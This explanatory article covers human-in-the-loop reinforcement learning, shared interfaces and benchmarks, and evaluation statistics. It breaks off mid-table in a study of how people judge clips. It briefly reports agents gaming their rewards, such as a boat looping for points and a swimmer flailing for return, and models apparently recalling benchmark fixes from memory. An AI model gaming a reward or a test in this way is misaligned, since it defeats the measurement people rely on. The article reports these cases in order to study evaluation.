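# Shared interfaces and benchmarks for human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

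## What is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, and what could be shared between studies?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people supply feedback, actions or instructions, or act as the agent's partners, while it trains or while researchers evaluate it. Agents trained this way control simulated bodies, play video games, move robot arms and write text.

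Most studies in the field use their own software, participants and tasks, so readers often can't tell which of two methods works better. Shared tools might help, but "shared" can mean several things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these studies work.

### The loop

Take the two-legged robot in Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a task from a widely used library of environments (an environment is the task program or physical setting in which the agent acts). The robot has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, and it lives in a flat, simulated world where the only directions are left, right, up and down. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time the agent receives an observation: 17 numbers that give the torso's height, the angles of the joints and how fast everything is moving. It responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each of the six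 hinges. The simulator moves the body accordingly and returns the next observation, together with a reward:

reward = 1 (while upright) + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared torques)

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the 17 numbers into the six. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps unless the walker falls first. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight. A walker that moves forward at 2 metres per second with every torque at 0.5 earns just under 3 per step, or about 3,000 in a full episode. One that stands still and applies no torque earns 1,000. One that dives forward at 4 metres per second and hits the ground after 50 steps earns about 250. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

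The three terms that the reward's designer chose do not measure gait. A robot that drags one foot at 2 metres per second gets the same reward as one walking normally at that speed, provided the torques match. Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that all reinforcement learning has humans in the loop, because people choose the problem, the actions, the observations and the reward. That seems right, but this definition is too broad to help compare experiments. The narrower sense covers people who take part during training or evaluation.

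Researchers usually want people in the loop because rewards are hard to write down. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car on a busy street, and point to agents that exploit loopholes in their reward formulas. Taylor's examples of this are a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a reward loop and never finished its course.

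### Where a person can enter

The simplest way for a person to take part is to score the agent's behavior. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, an early system in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a model of the trainer's scores and takes whichever action the model rates highest. It doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines, while the strongest automatic methods had learned nothing by that point. After thousands of games, those methods cleared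 hundreds of thousands of lines, so human scoring led to faster early learning but lower peak performance.

A key press alone does not show which action a person is judging or by what standard. The simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Algorithms also interpret presses differently. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, TAMER treats a press as a rating of the action itself, while a later method, COACH, treats it as a rating relative to the agent's current policy. If a walker that used to fall over takes a wobbly step, that step counts as good under COACH but may count as poor under TAMER.

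Comparisons require less of the person, who watches two clips and picks the better one. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recommends them for tasks that people find difficult to demonstrate or score.

Demonstrating a task requires more of a person. To demonstrate the walker's gait directly, someone would have to set six torques 125 times a second, which nobody can do by hand. A person is much more likely to succeed at guiding a robot arm through a grasp.

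Overriding sits between judging and demonstrating, and much of the recent work on physical robots relies on it. The person lets the robot act and takes the controls when things go wrong. Methods differ in when the human steps in and in what happens to the data afterwards, according to the account in *BEE* (2026), a robotics paper. With DAgger, a person supplies the action they would have taken in the states the learner reached; with HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over; HIL-SERL combines demonstrations with takeovers at the spots where the robot tends to fail. One and the same takeover can then serve as an example to imitate, as information about reward or, in *OHP-RL* (2026), as a reference signal that shapes the policy update directly. The cost is attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue,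 delay and expense limit how long anyone can train a robot like this. (They are proposing a method that does without the person, so they have a reason to stress the point, but it is hard to doubt.)

People can also instruct an agent in words. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) proposes a software framework for experiments with people and agents. In one use case, a participant types subtasks for an agent in the game Minecraft. For the walker, the instruction might be "keep your torso upright".

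Finally, the person can be a partner. The same framework lists teams of people and agents in a game of pursuit. A lone walker has no partner, but if two walkers carried a plank, a person could control one of them. That person would be doing part of the task rather than judging it. Their skill and habits would affect the result, and a clumsy partner would lower a good agent's score.

Researchers have not agreed on a list of these roles. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers three kinds of input (reward, action and demonstration) and leaves out partners. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten types of feedback. They reserve the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) for cases where the feedback defines the agent's objective, which excludes feedback that only speeds up learning towards an existing reward.

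### Learning from comparisons, step by step

Comparison became the best-known form of feedback after *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it worked with neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. The paper's method applies to the walker as follows.

1. Collect segments. The walker starts with a random policy and flails about. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of 1.5 seconds, each a sequence of observations and actions with no reward attached.
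2. Ask for a comparison. A person sees two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". To choose the pairs, the software draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which several reward models disagree most. (This is a crude rule, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.)
3. Fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each moment, so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
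4. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the predicted reward in place of a real one. The walker now behaves differently, which yields new clips, and the process goes back to step 1.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes these as consecutive phases, but in the 2017 system they ran at the same time.

Step 3 needs a link between rewards and choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the predicted reward summed over a clip $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

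$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

If the two clips have predicted returns of 5 and 4, then $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$, so the better clip is preferred with probability 148.4 / 203.0, or about 0.73. Returns of 105 and 104 also give 0.73 because the probability depends only on the gap, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The size of the gap represents how reliably people agree with the model. Increasing it from 1 to 10 raises the probability above 0.9999.

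Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. If the person picks the clip with return 5, the penalty is 0.31. If they pick the other, it is 1.31, and the network's weights change more to narrow the gap. For a tie, the penalty is the average of the two. Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability that the person picks the clip with return 5 from 0.73 to 0.71, and caps the probability for any clip at 0.95.

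The formula assumes that a judge adds up quality over the clip, giving a stumble the same weight at the start as at the end. It also assumes that all judges use the same scale.

The loop is repeated because the policy reaches new situations as it trains, and clips collected at the beginning may not cover them. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, using simulated answers. In the table-tennis game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to win them, and it played the same rally over and over.

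With 700 human comparisons per task, each taking three to five seconds, the full method performed nearly as well as ordinary training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The paper is well known, but its evidence from real people is limited. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the comparison curves for the robotics tasks average five runs. For two of the eight robotics tasks, one of the paper's authors did the labelling.

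### Four things to share

The walker study has an interface, a feedback format and a study protocol, and it could be part of a benchmark. A research group can adopt any one of these from another group without the rest.

An interface is the fixed set of calls and data types that the agent, environment and person use to exchange information. Without a person, the walker needs only two calls. One starts an episode, and the other sends six torques and returns an observation and a reward. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) gave many tasks the same calls, and *Gymnasium* (2024) is its maintained successor. Aydın and colleagues want a similar shared interface for the human side.

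A feedback format specifies how researchers record a judgement. Christiano and colleagues stored the two clips and a pair of weights: (1, 0) if the first clip won, (0, 1) if the second did, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. They discarded "can't tell" answers. A file in this format doesn't include who answered, how many comparisons they couldn't judge, or how they understood the question.

The study protocol covers who takes part, what they are told, what they are asked, and when and how often they are asked. The contractors who judged the walker read instructions that defined its "center" as the joint where the three limbs meet. They were to judge first by how far this joint moved to the right, and to use height to break near-ties. Those who judged Atari games had to play each game for five minutes beforehand. Knox and Stone had instructions read aloud to Tetris trainers from outside computer science,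 and counted only each trainer's third run. Such details can matter as much as the algorithm. On the four-legged Ant robot, human labels worked better than simulated labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data, rules and scores on which people compare methods. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for learning from preferences because the area had none in common use. It uses simulated judges instead of human ones to keep the benchmark fast.

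Two groups that report results for "Walker2d" may have run different tasks, even if they used the same calls. Equal returns on different versions of the walker don't mean equal performance. Up to version 4, the robot's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. In version 5 both have 1.9, which makes the right foot slide less and take more force to move, according to Gymnasium's notes. Christiano and colleagues also removed their walker's penalty on large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque, and stopped episodes from ending at a fall, because the ending itself reveals that falling is bad.

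Labels stored in the same format may still not be comparable. Suppose both groups use the same version and store triples in the same format, but one asks judges "which robot got further to the right?" and the other asks "which one walks more naturally?" Given a fast lurch and a slow, steady stride, the first group's judges would choose the lurch and the second group's would choose the stride. Any program that reads one file will read the other, so someone who merged them would train a reward model on contradictory labels without getting an error message.

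The source of the labels can matter even when the task, the stored behaviour and the format are held constant. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports scores for a walker trained from fixed datasets, with labels from either a script or crowdworkers. On one dataset the scores were almost the same, at 76.9 with scripted labels and 76.0 with crowd labels. On another, with the same training algorithm and a simple reward network, scripted labels scored −0.3 and crowd labels 20.6. When a transformer, a more elaborate kind of network, replaced the simple one, the order reversed, with scripted labels scoring 33.2 and crowd labels 1.8. The two higher scores on that dataset have spreads of more than 30 points either way, so they don't show whether crowds are better or worse than scripts. Readers can learn little from a score such as "20.6 on walker2d" without knowing who gave the labels, which network learned from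 them, and how much the runs differed.

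## Why would common standards help, and what did they do elsewhere in machine learning?

To show that one method beats another, a researcher has to run both under the same conditions, because otherwise the conditions might explain the difference. When every group builds its own setup, many conditions change at once. Suppose two groups train the walker but differ in the task version, the questions for the judges, the judges themselves, the amount of feedback and the reward network. If one group gets a higher return, the cause could be its method, any of those five differences, or some combination. Testing a method under every combination of the five, with only two options for each, would take 32 experiments, and recruiting participants for all of them is impractical.

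A shared setup is supposed to solve this by holding the conditions fixed. It also reduces the code people have to write. Connecting 10 algorithms to 20 tasks can take 200 pieces of custom code, but with a common interface it takes 30, because each algorithm and each task has to fit the interface only once.

Most of this is close to common sense. It is less certain that a shared setup actually holds the conditions fixed, but other parts of machine learning have about sixty years of experience with that.

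### Shared data and hidden tests

Around 1960, several American laboratories had programs that read handwritten characters, but each had been tested only by its creators. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other people's methods on them. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% got 19.6% on the shared characters, according to Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*. The new characters may have been harder, so the first figure wasn't necessarily wrong, but nobody could sensibly have compared it with another laboratory's number. Highleyman offered copies of the characters to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. One inventor of the method that had scored 19.6% trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from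 the other ten, which is probably the first documented case of a separate test set.

Shared evaluation became a formal procedure in speech recognition in the 1980s. Funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because its results often fell short of what was promised. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation in response. In the procedure, known as the common task method or Common Task Framework, every team gets the same training data, an organiser holds back the test data, and one agreed score determines who did best. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) says that the speech researcher Jelinek helped drive the idea and that it soon spread to machine translation.

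One of the programme's first products was TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, first released on CD-ROM in 1988. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, curated the programme's data. Kenneth Church, quoted in the chapter, recalls that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

Hourly testing speeds up research, but it also makes the test results less reliable. Someone who tries a thousand variants and keeps the best will end up with one that suits that test set, partly by luck. The usual defence is to hold back some data that nobody can practise on. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, the company kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for a running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner, so tuning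 an entry to the leaderboard alone would do little to help a team win. NIST takes a similar approach today. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes a contest that used previously unreleased recordings, which the organisers divided into "Progress" and "Test" subsets.

### ImageNet, and what its rankings mean

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that about 49,000 crowdworkers from 167 countries labelled over several years. No laboratory would repeat that work just to test one new idea. From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest whose best-known task was to sort images into 1,000 categories. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, and much of the field then switched to deep learning.

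Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that the sharing mattered more than the neural networks. He says a field speeds up when its researchers share data and rerunnable code and compete on common challenges, and noticeably slows if even one of these is missing. He presents this as his opinion, and it would be hard to test. He also estimates that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived, which alone could account for much of the progress.

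There is better evidence that the contest's model rankings apply to other datasets. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that summarises a forthcoming book, reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models on it from scratch, the models came out in the same order. The accuracy figures, however, did not carry over from one dataset to another.

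Comparing models still requires common data, even though the models keep the same order when the dataset changes, because researchers produced each of those rankings by running all the models on one dataset. Nobody could have found that order by comparing one model's score on CIFAR-10 with another's on ImageNet, which is roughly what readers do when they compare two human-in-the-loop studies.

### Atari games: one environment, many sets of rules

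*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave reinforcement learning its own shared test, built on a free emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. A program sees the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and picks one of 18 joystick actions, and the change in the game's score is the reward. Dozens of games work through this one interface. Other people had designed the games long before, so researchers could not shape them to suit a favourite algorithm.

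Bellemare and colleagues also proposed tuning each method on five games and then testing it on 50 others. This was useful immediately, because one of their own methods, which was designed to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the rest.

Other researchers followed the rule only some of the time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that hundreds of papers had used the software with many different procedures. Some ended a training episode when the player lost a life, others when the game was over. Some tuned their settings on all the games, or separately for each one. Some trained for a fixed number of episodes, which gives extra practice to agents that are already good, because in many games a good player survives longer. Some reported the best policy seen at any point in training,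 others the final one. Researchers compared scores across papers anyway, partly because rerunning someone else's method took so much computation. The customary training run of 200 million frames amounts to about 38 days of continuous play.

One of these choices could reverse a ranking. The original software had no randomness, so the same moves always led to the same result. Some of the same researchers wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It replays the best sequence of moves it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. Under an earlier testing procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. They ran the Brute alongside two learning algorithms, DQN (which uses a neural network)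 and Sarsa (here with hand-designed features).

| Average score | Asterix, no randomness | Asterix, sticky actions | Space Invaders, no randomness | Space Invaders, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute goes from first to last on both games. On the other three games in the comparison, it was already behind. DQN and Sarsa also swap places on Space Invaders. These rankings changed even though all the agents used the same software and games. A shared environment standardizes only the conditions that the software controls, and each laboratory still chooses the rest.

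### Gym and Gymnasium

*OpenAI Gym* extended the idea from Atari to almost any task a programmer might write. An algorithm calls `reset` to start an episode and `step` to act. `step` returns the observation, the reward, a yes-or-no flag called `done` that marks the end of an episode, and a slot for extra information. The environment also specifies the format of its observations and actions, so an algorithm can check in advance that the walker's observations contain 17 numbers and its actions contain six.

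Gym's `done` flag was a mistake because it did not clearly separate two reasons an episode can end. Something may happen in the task, as when the walker falls, or the researcher's time limit may run out. *Gymnasium* replaced `done` with `terminated`, for an ending that depends on the state of the task, and `truncated`, for a cut-off such as a time limit.

The distinction matters because many algorithms learn by estimating future rewards. They keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the discounted rewards still to come from a state $s$. After each step, which earned a reward $r$ and led to the state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target:

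$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. If a walker with a steady gait earns 3 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its future rewards are worth 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. If the time limit stops it after step 1,000, the correct target is still 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a fall sets the target at 3. The time can't be inferred from the walker's 17 numbers, so the same stride gets a target of 300 mid-episode and 3 at the end.

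The choice of flag can also change what counts as good behaviour. *Gymnasium* gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the best driver may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If crossing only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue, and finishes a little slower.

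### Why these tools spread, and what they left out

Gym deliberately specified only the environment and not the agent, so researchers with quite different algorithms could adopt it without rewriting them. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) credits Gym with letting researchers test an algorithm on a wide range of tasks with no integration work. The UCI repository of datasets, an older resource, succeeded for similar reasons. The *Datasets* chapter quotes Pat Langley, who remembers that researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones.

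Free working code also helped. Bellemare and colleagues released their benchmark agents along with the Atari software, so a newcomer could start from a program that already played the games. Libraries such as Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL now provide implementations of algorithms that work with any Gymnasium environment.

Popular software also needs maintainers. Gymnasium began as a copy of Gym that other developers took over and extended, and they also fixed `done`. The maintainers of both projects promise to raise a task's version number whenever its behaviour changes, for example from `CartPole-v0` to `CartPole-v1`, so that readers know not to mix results from different versions.

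These explanations for the tools' success are plausible, but nobody has tested them. The Gym paper cites an earlier common interface for reinforcement learning, RL-Glue, from 2009, which never became the standard that Gym did. OpenAI's prominence may have mattered as much to Gym's success as good design.

Gym sets no rules for how long to train, how to tune a method or how to summarise its results. It has no hidden test set, because the agent learns on the same task it is scored on, and running everyone's code on unseen tasks would take too much computing. *OpenAI Gym* asked users to publish a write-up and their code so that other researchers could spot methods that had only adapted to the test. Gym also added its own kind of randomness to Atari games, making each action last for a random number of frames, so two papers could both report "Atari" scores for games that behaved differently.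 Neither Gym nor its successor, Gymnasium, provided for experiments with people. Aydın and colleagues say that Gymnasium set the de facto standard, but they built their own platform partly because existing libraries don't cover the range of ways in which people and agents interact.

### A score belongs to an agent and an interface

A recent case shows how much the software connecting a model to a benchmark can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its organisers tested GPT-6 Astra, a new language model from OpenAI, with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model, sends back its moves and determines what information the model keeps between turns. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward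 only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other harness. Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons before it moves. When both used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the harness.

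The harness also affects what a researcher would conclude about reasoning effort. Across six reasoning settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, and only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A laboratory using only the Standard harness would report that reasoning effort makes a large difference on these games. With only the Provider Adapter, it would report that effort hardly matters, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

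News coverage mixed up the two tests almost immediately. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still a huge improvement.

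Astra's two scores measure different things, so neither is the real one. ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had already complained about the first kind of test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, shows Sol solving all six levels of a game with retained reasoning and condensed conversations switched on. With the official harness, no leading model on that game's leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its point about memory is sound. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems right. In an experiment with people, the video player, the buttons and the time allowed for an answer are also part of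 the interface, and there is no reason to expect them to matter less than memory settings do.

### What could go wrong

People who dislike benchmarks have a long list of complaints, and the history above bears out several of them.

Overfitting is a familiar risk of shared benchmarks. Test sets are supposed to stay locked away, but researchers put theirs online and reused them many times. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay concedes that, by the textbook, this should have failed. On ImageNet, at least the rankings held up, and the benchmark supported real improvements for nearly a decade. That record is less reassuring for today's language models, which train on text from much of the web, because a weaker model may have seen more material that resembles the test. The essay proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it, which should even out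 the preparation.

A shared test can also contain faulty questions, which mislead everyone who uses it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the existing code, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, it had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features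 that were not in the description.

OpenAI picked those 138 because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the 500. If no system could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so leading models were close to the highest score they could reach legitimately. But GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original repairs or problem details from memory. A higher score might therefore reflect memorization rather than better programming.

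OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

This looks like an argument against shared tests, but I think it is closer to an argument for maintaining them.

A private test would also have had faults, but nobody outside the laboratory would have looked for them. The audit took at least 828 expert reviews (six for each of 138 problems), which makes sense only for a widely used test. Plans for a benchmark should therefore include a budget for repairs.

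The criticism that benchmarks narrow research is harder to answer. ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories include 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Of TIMIT's 630 speakers, 578 were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. A method may do well on such data because it suits those particular categories or speakers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives experimental evidence that the choice of tasks strongly affects how methods compare, and argues that a new method has to fit the accepted tasks before anyone will notice its merits. Adding more varied tasks helps, but combining them into one ranking makes the benchmark behave like an election with many voters. The Max Planck essay points out that adding a few weak models can then change the order of the leaders. Publishing the results for each task separately avoids that problem, though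 readers then have to decide which tasks they care about.

A field can settle on a standard too early. Highleyman called his characters a "temporary standard" and said that a proper one should be better thought out and more complete, but researchers adopted them because they were available. Orr and Kang note that standards are hard to change. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Gym. Its creators listed tasks with several agents as future work in 2016, and *Unified Distributed Environment* found that Gym still lacked them in 2022. By then a separate library, PettingZoo, provided them.

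Version numbers reduce this problem by letting maintainers correct mistakes openly, but each correction means old results can no longer be compared directly with new ones. It is safer to standardise a small part that people already understand and leave the rest open. `reset` and `step` were good candidates because researchers largely agreed about what an environment does. They have agreed much less about how to ask people for their judgement. An early European report on evaluating language technology, *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, called for common test material and uniform scoring across projects. It also observed that methods for collecting people's ratings and pairwise comparisons were well developed in general, but not for measuring what people thought of language software. It asked for controlled, repeatable tests with users.

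## Why are two human-in-the-loop results so hard to compare?

Suppose two teams train the same version of the walker from human comparisons. One reports a normalised return of 0.80, meaning 80% of what an agent earns when it trains on the task's true reward, and the other reports 0.70. The first team may have the better method, or it may have had luckier training runs or participants who did twice as much work. Papers often leave out the details needed to tell which explanation is right.

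### Identical settings, different results

Training involves chance even when no people take part. The network starts with random weights, and the agent tries random actions. A number called the random seed determines both, so a different seed can lead to a different result.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that so large a gap would be very unlikely if the groups were alike. That p-value deserves some caution, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will show larger gaps than others. Still, a laboratory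 that does only five runs can't tell whether its average is high by luck. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

They also ran three publicly available versions of TRPO with the same network and settings. These are the average final returns over five runs, with standard errors:

| Version of TRPO | Hopper (one-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
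|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

Someone who wanted to show that a new method beats TRPO on HalfCheetah could compare it with a version of TRPO that scores 1,939 or one that scores 205. Settings matter as much. PPO, another standard algorithm, averaged 2,790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. Rankings also depend on the task. DDPG came first of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and last on Walker2d.

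A high return doesn't always mean the agent has learned the task. On a swimming task, an agent could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, and its learning curve looked successful. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos as well as returns.

Recommended statistical practice has improved since then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended two now-familiar tools. One is the interquartile mean, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) defines as the average of the middle 50% of runs across all seeds and tasks. If eight runs have normalised returns of 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.72, 0.76, 0.78, 0.85 and 2.50, the ordinary mean is 0.87, which is higher than seven of the eight returns. The interquartile mean drops the bottom two and the top two and gives 0.74. The interquartile mean also needs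 fewer runs than the median for the same precision.

The other tool is the stratified bootstrap confidence interval. The researcher draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, task by task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. With very small samples, such as three runs, the intervals come out too narrow.

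The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of scores. If each run learns from a different participant, the bottom quarter may come from people for whom the method doesn't work. A paper that reports the interquartile mean should therefore also show every participant's score.

Current advice is stricter than it was in 2017. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reporting one seed "an anecdote," not evaluation. It also recommends a correction when a study makes many comparisons, because some will look significant by chance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals for most comparisons and illustrates its advice with 30 runs.

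Practice has changed less, judging from two recent papers on learning from preferences and ratings. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) uses five seeds for its simulated experiments. So does *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), which presents R4, a method for learning from ratings. Both papers report significance tests, and the R4 paper also plots every run and corrects for multiple comparisons. The papers come from the same laboratory, so they can't represent the whole field, but they show that some researchers still use five seeds alongside the newer statistics.

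Significance tests can also mislead if they count scores instead of training runs. On a simulated walking task, R4 had an average final return of 737 against 627 for QPA, a rival method, with p = 0.005. Given the published averages and spreads, that p-value corresponds to 50 scores per method. But each method had only five training runs, and ten scores from the same run aren't independent. The paper also compares the two methods on the area under the learning curve. The published figures for that test match five values per method, and p = 0.649. R4 may well be better than QPA on this task, but five runs per method don't establish it.

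### The people, the question and the screen

Fixing the random seed does not make a human-in-the-loop experiment exactly repeatable, because a participant will remember the first session and may be tired by the second. Two people who want the same thing from an agent can also give opposite answers because they judge clips differently.

The standard formula for learning from comparisons assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum the partial return and contrasts it with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

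Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal six moves away. In clip A it drives three squares towards the goal. In clip B it drives three squares away from it and picks up two coins. Clip A earns −3 and clip B earns −1, so B has the higher partial return. But A ends three moves from the goal with 47 points still to come, for a total of 44, the best possible. B ends nine moves away with 41 to come, for a total of 40. A's regret is therefore 0 and B's is 4, which makes A the better clip by that measure. If the same formula converts both gaps into probabilities, someone who judges by partial return picks B 88% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks A 98% of the time.

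An algorithm that uses the wrong model of how people judge will learn the wrong reward, even from sensible answers. Most researchers respond by looking for a formula that describes people's judgments better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge in the way the formula describes. They taught all participants how a vehicle earns points in a grid-world game, so that everyone had the same goal, and then randomly assigned them to groups that differed in what they saw, learned or read.

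| What changed | Intended way of judging | People (changed group / control group) | Did choices move that way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed a number for each clip | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
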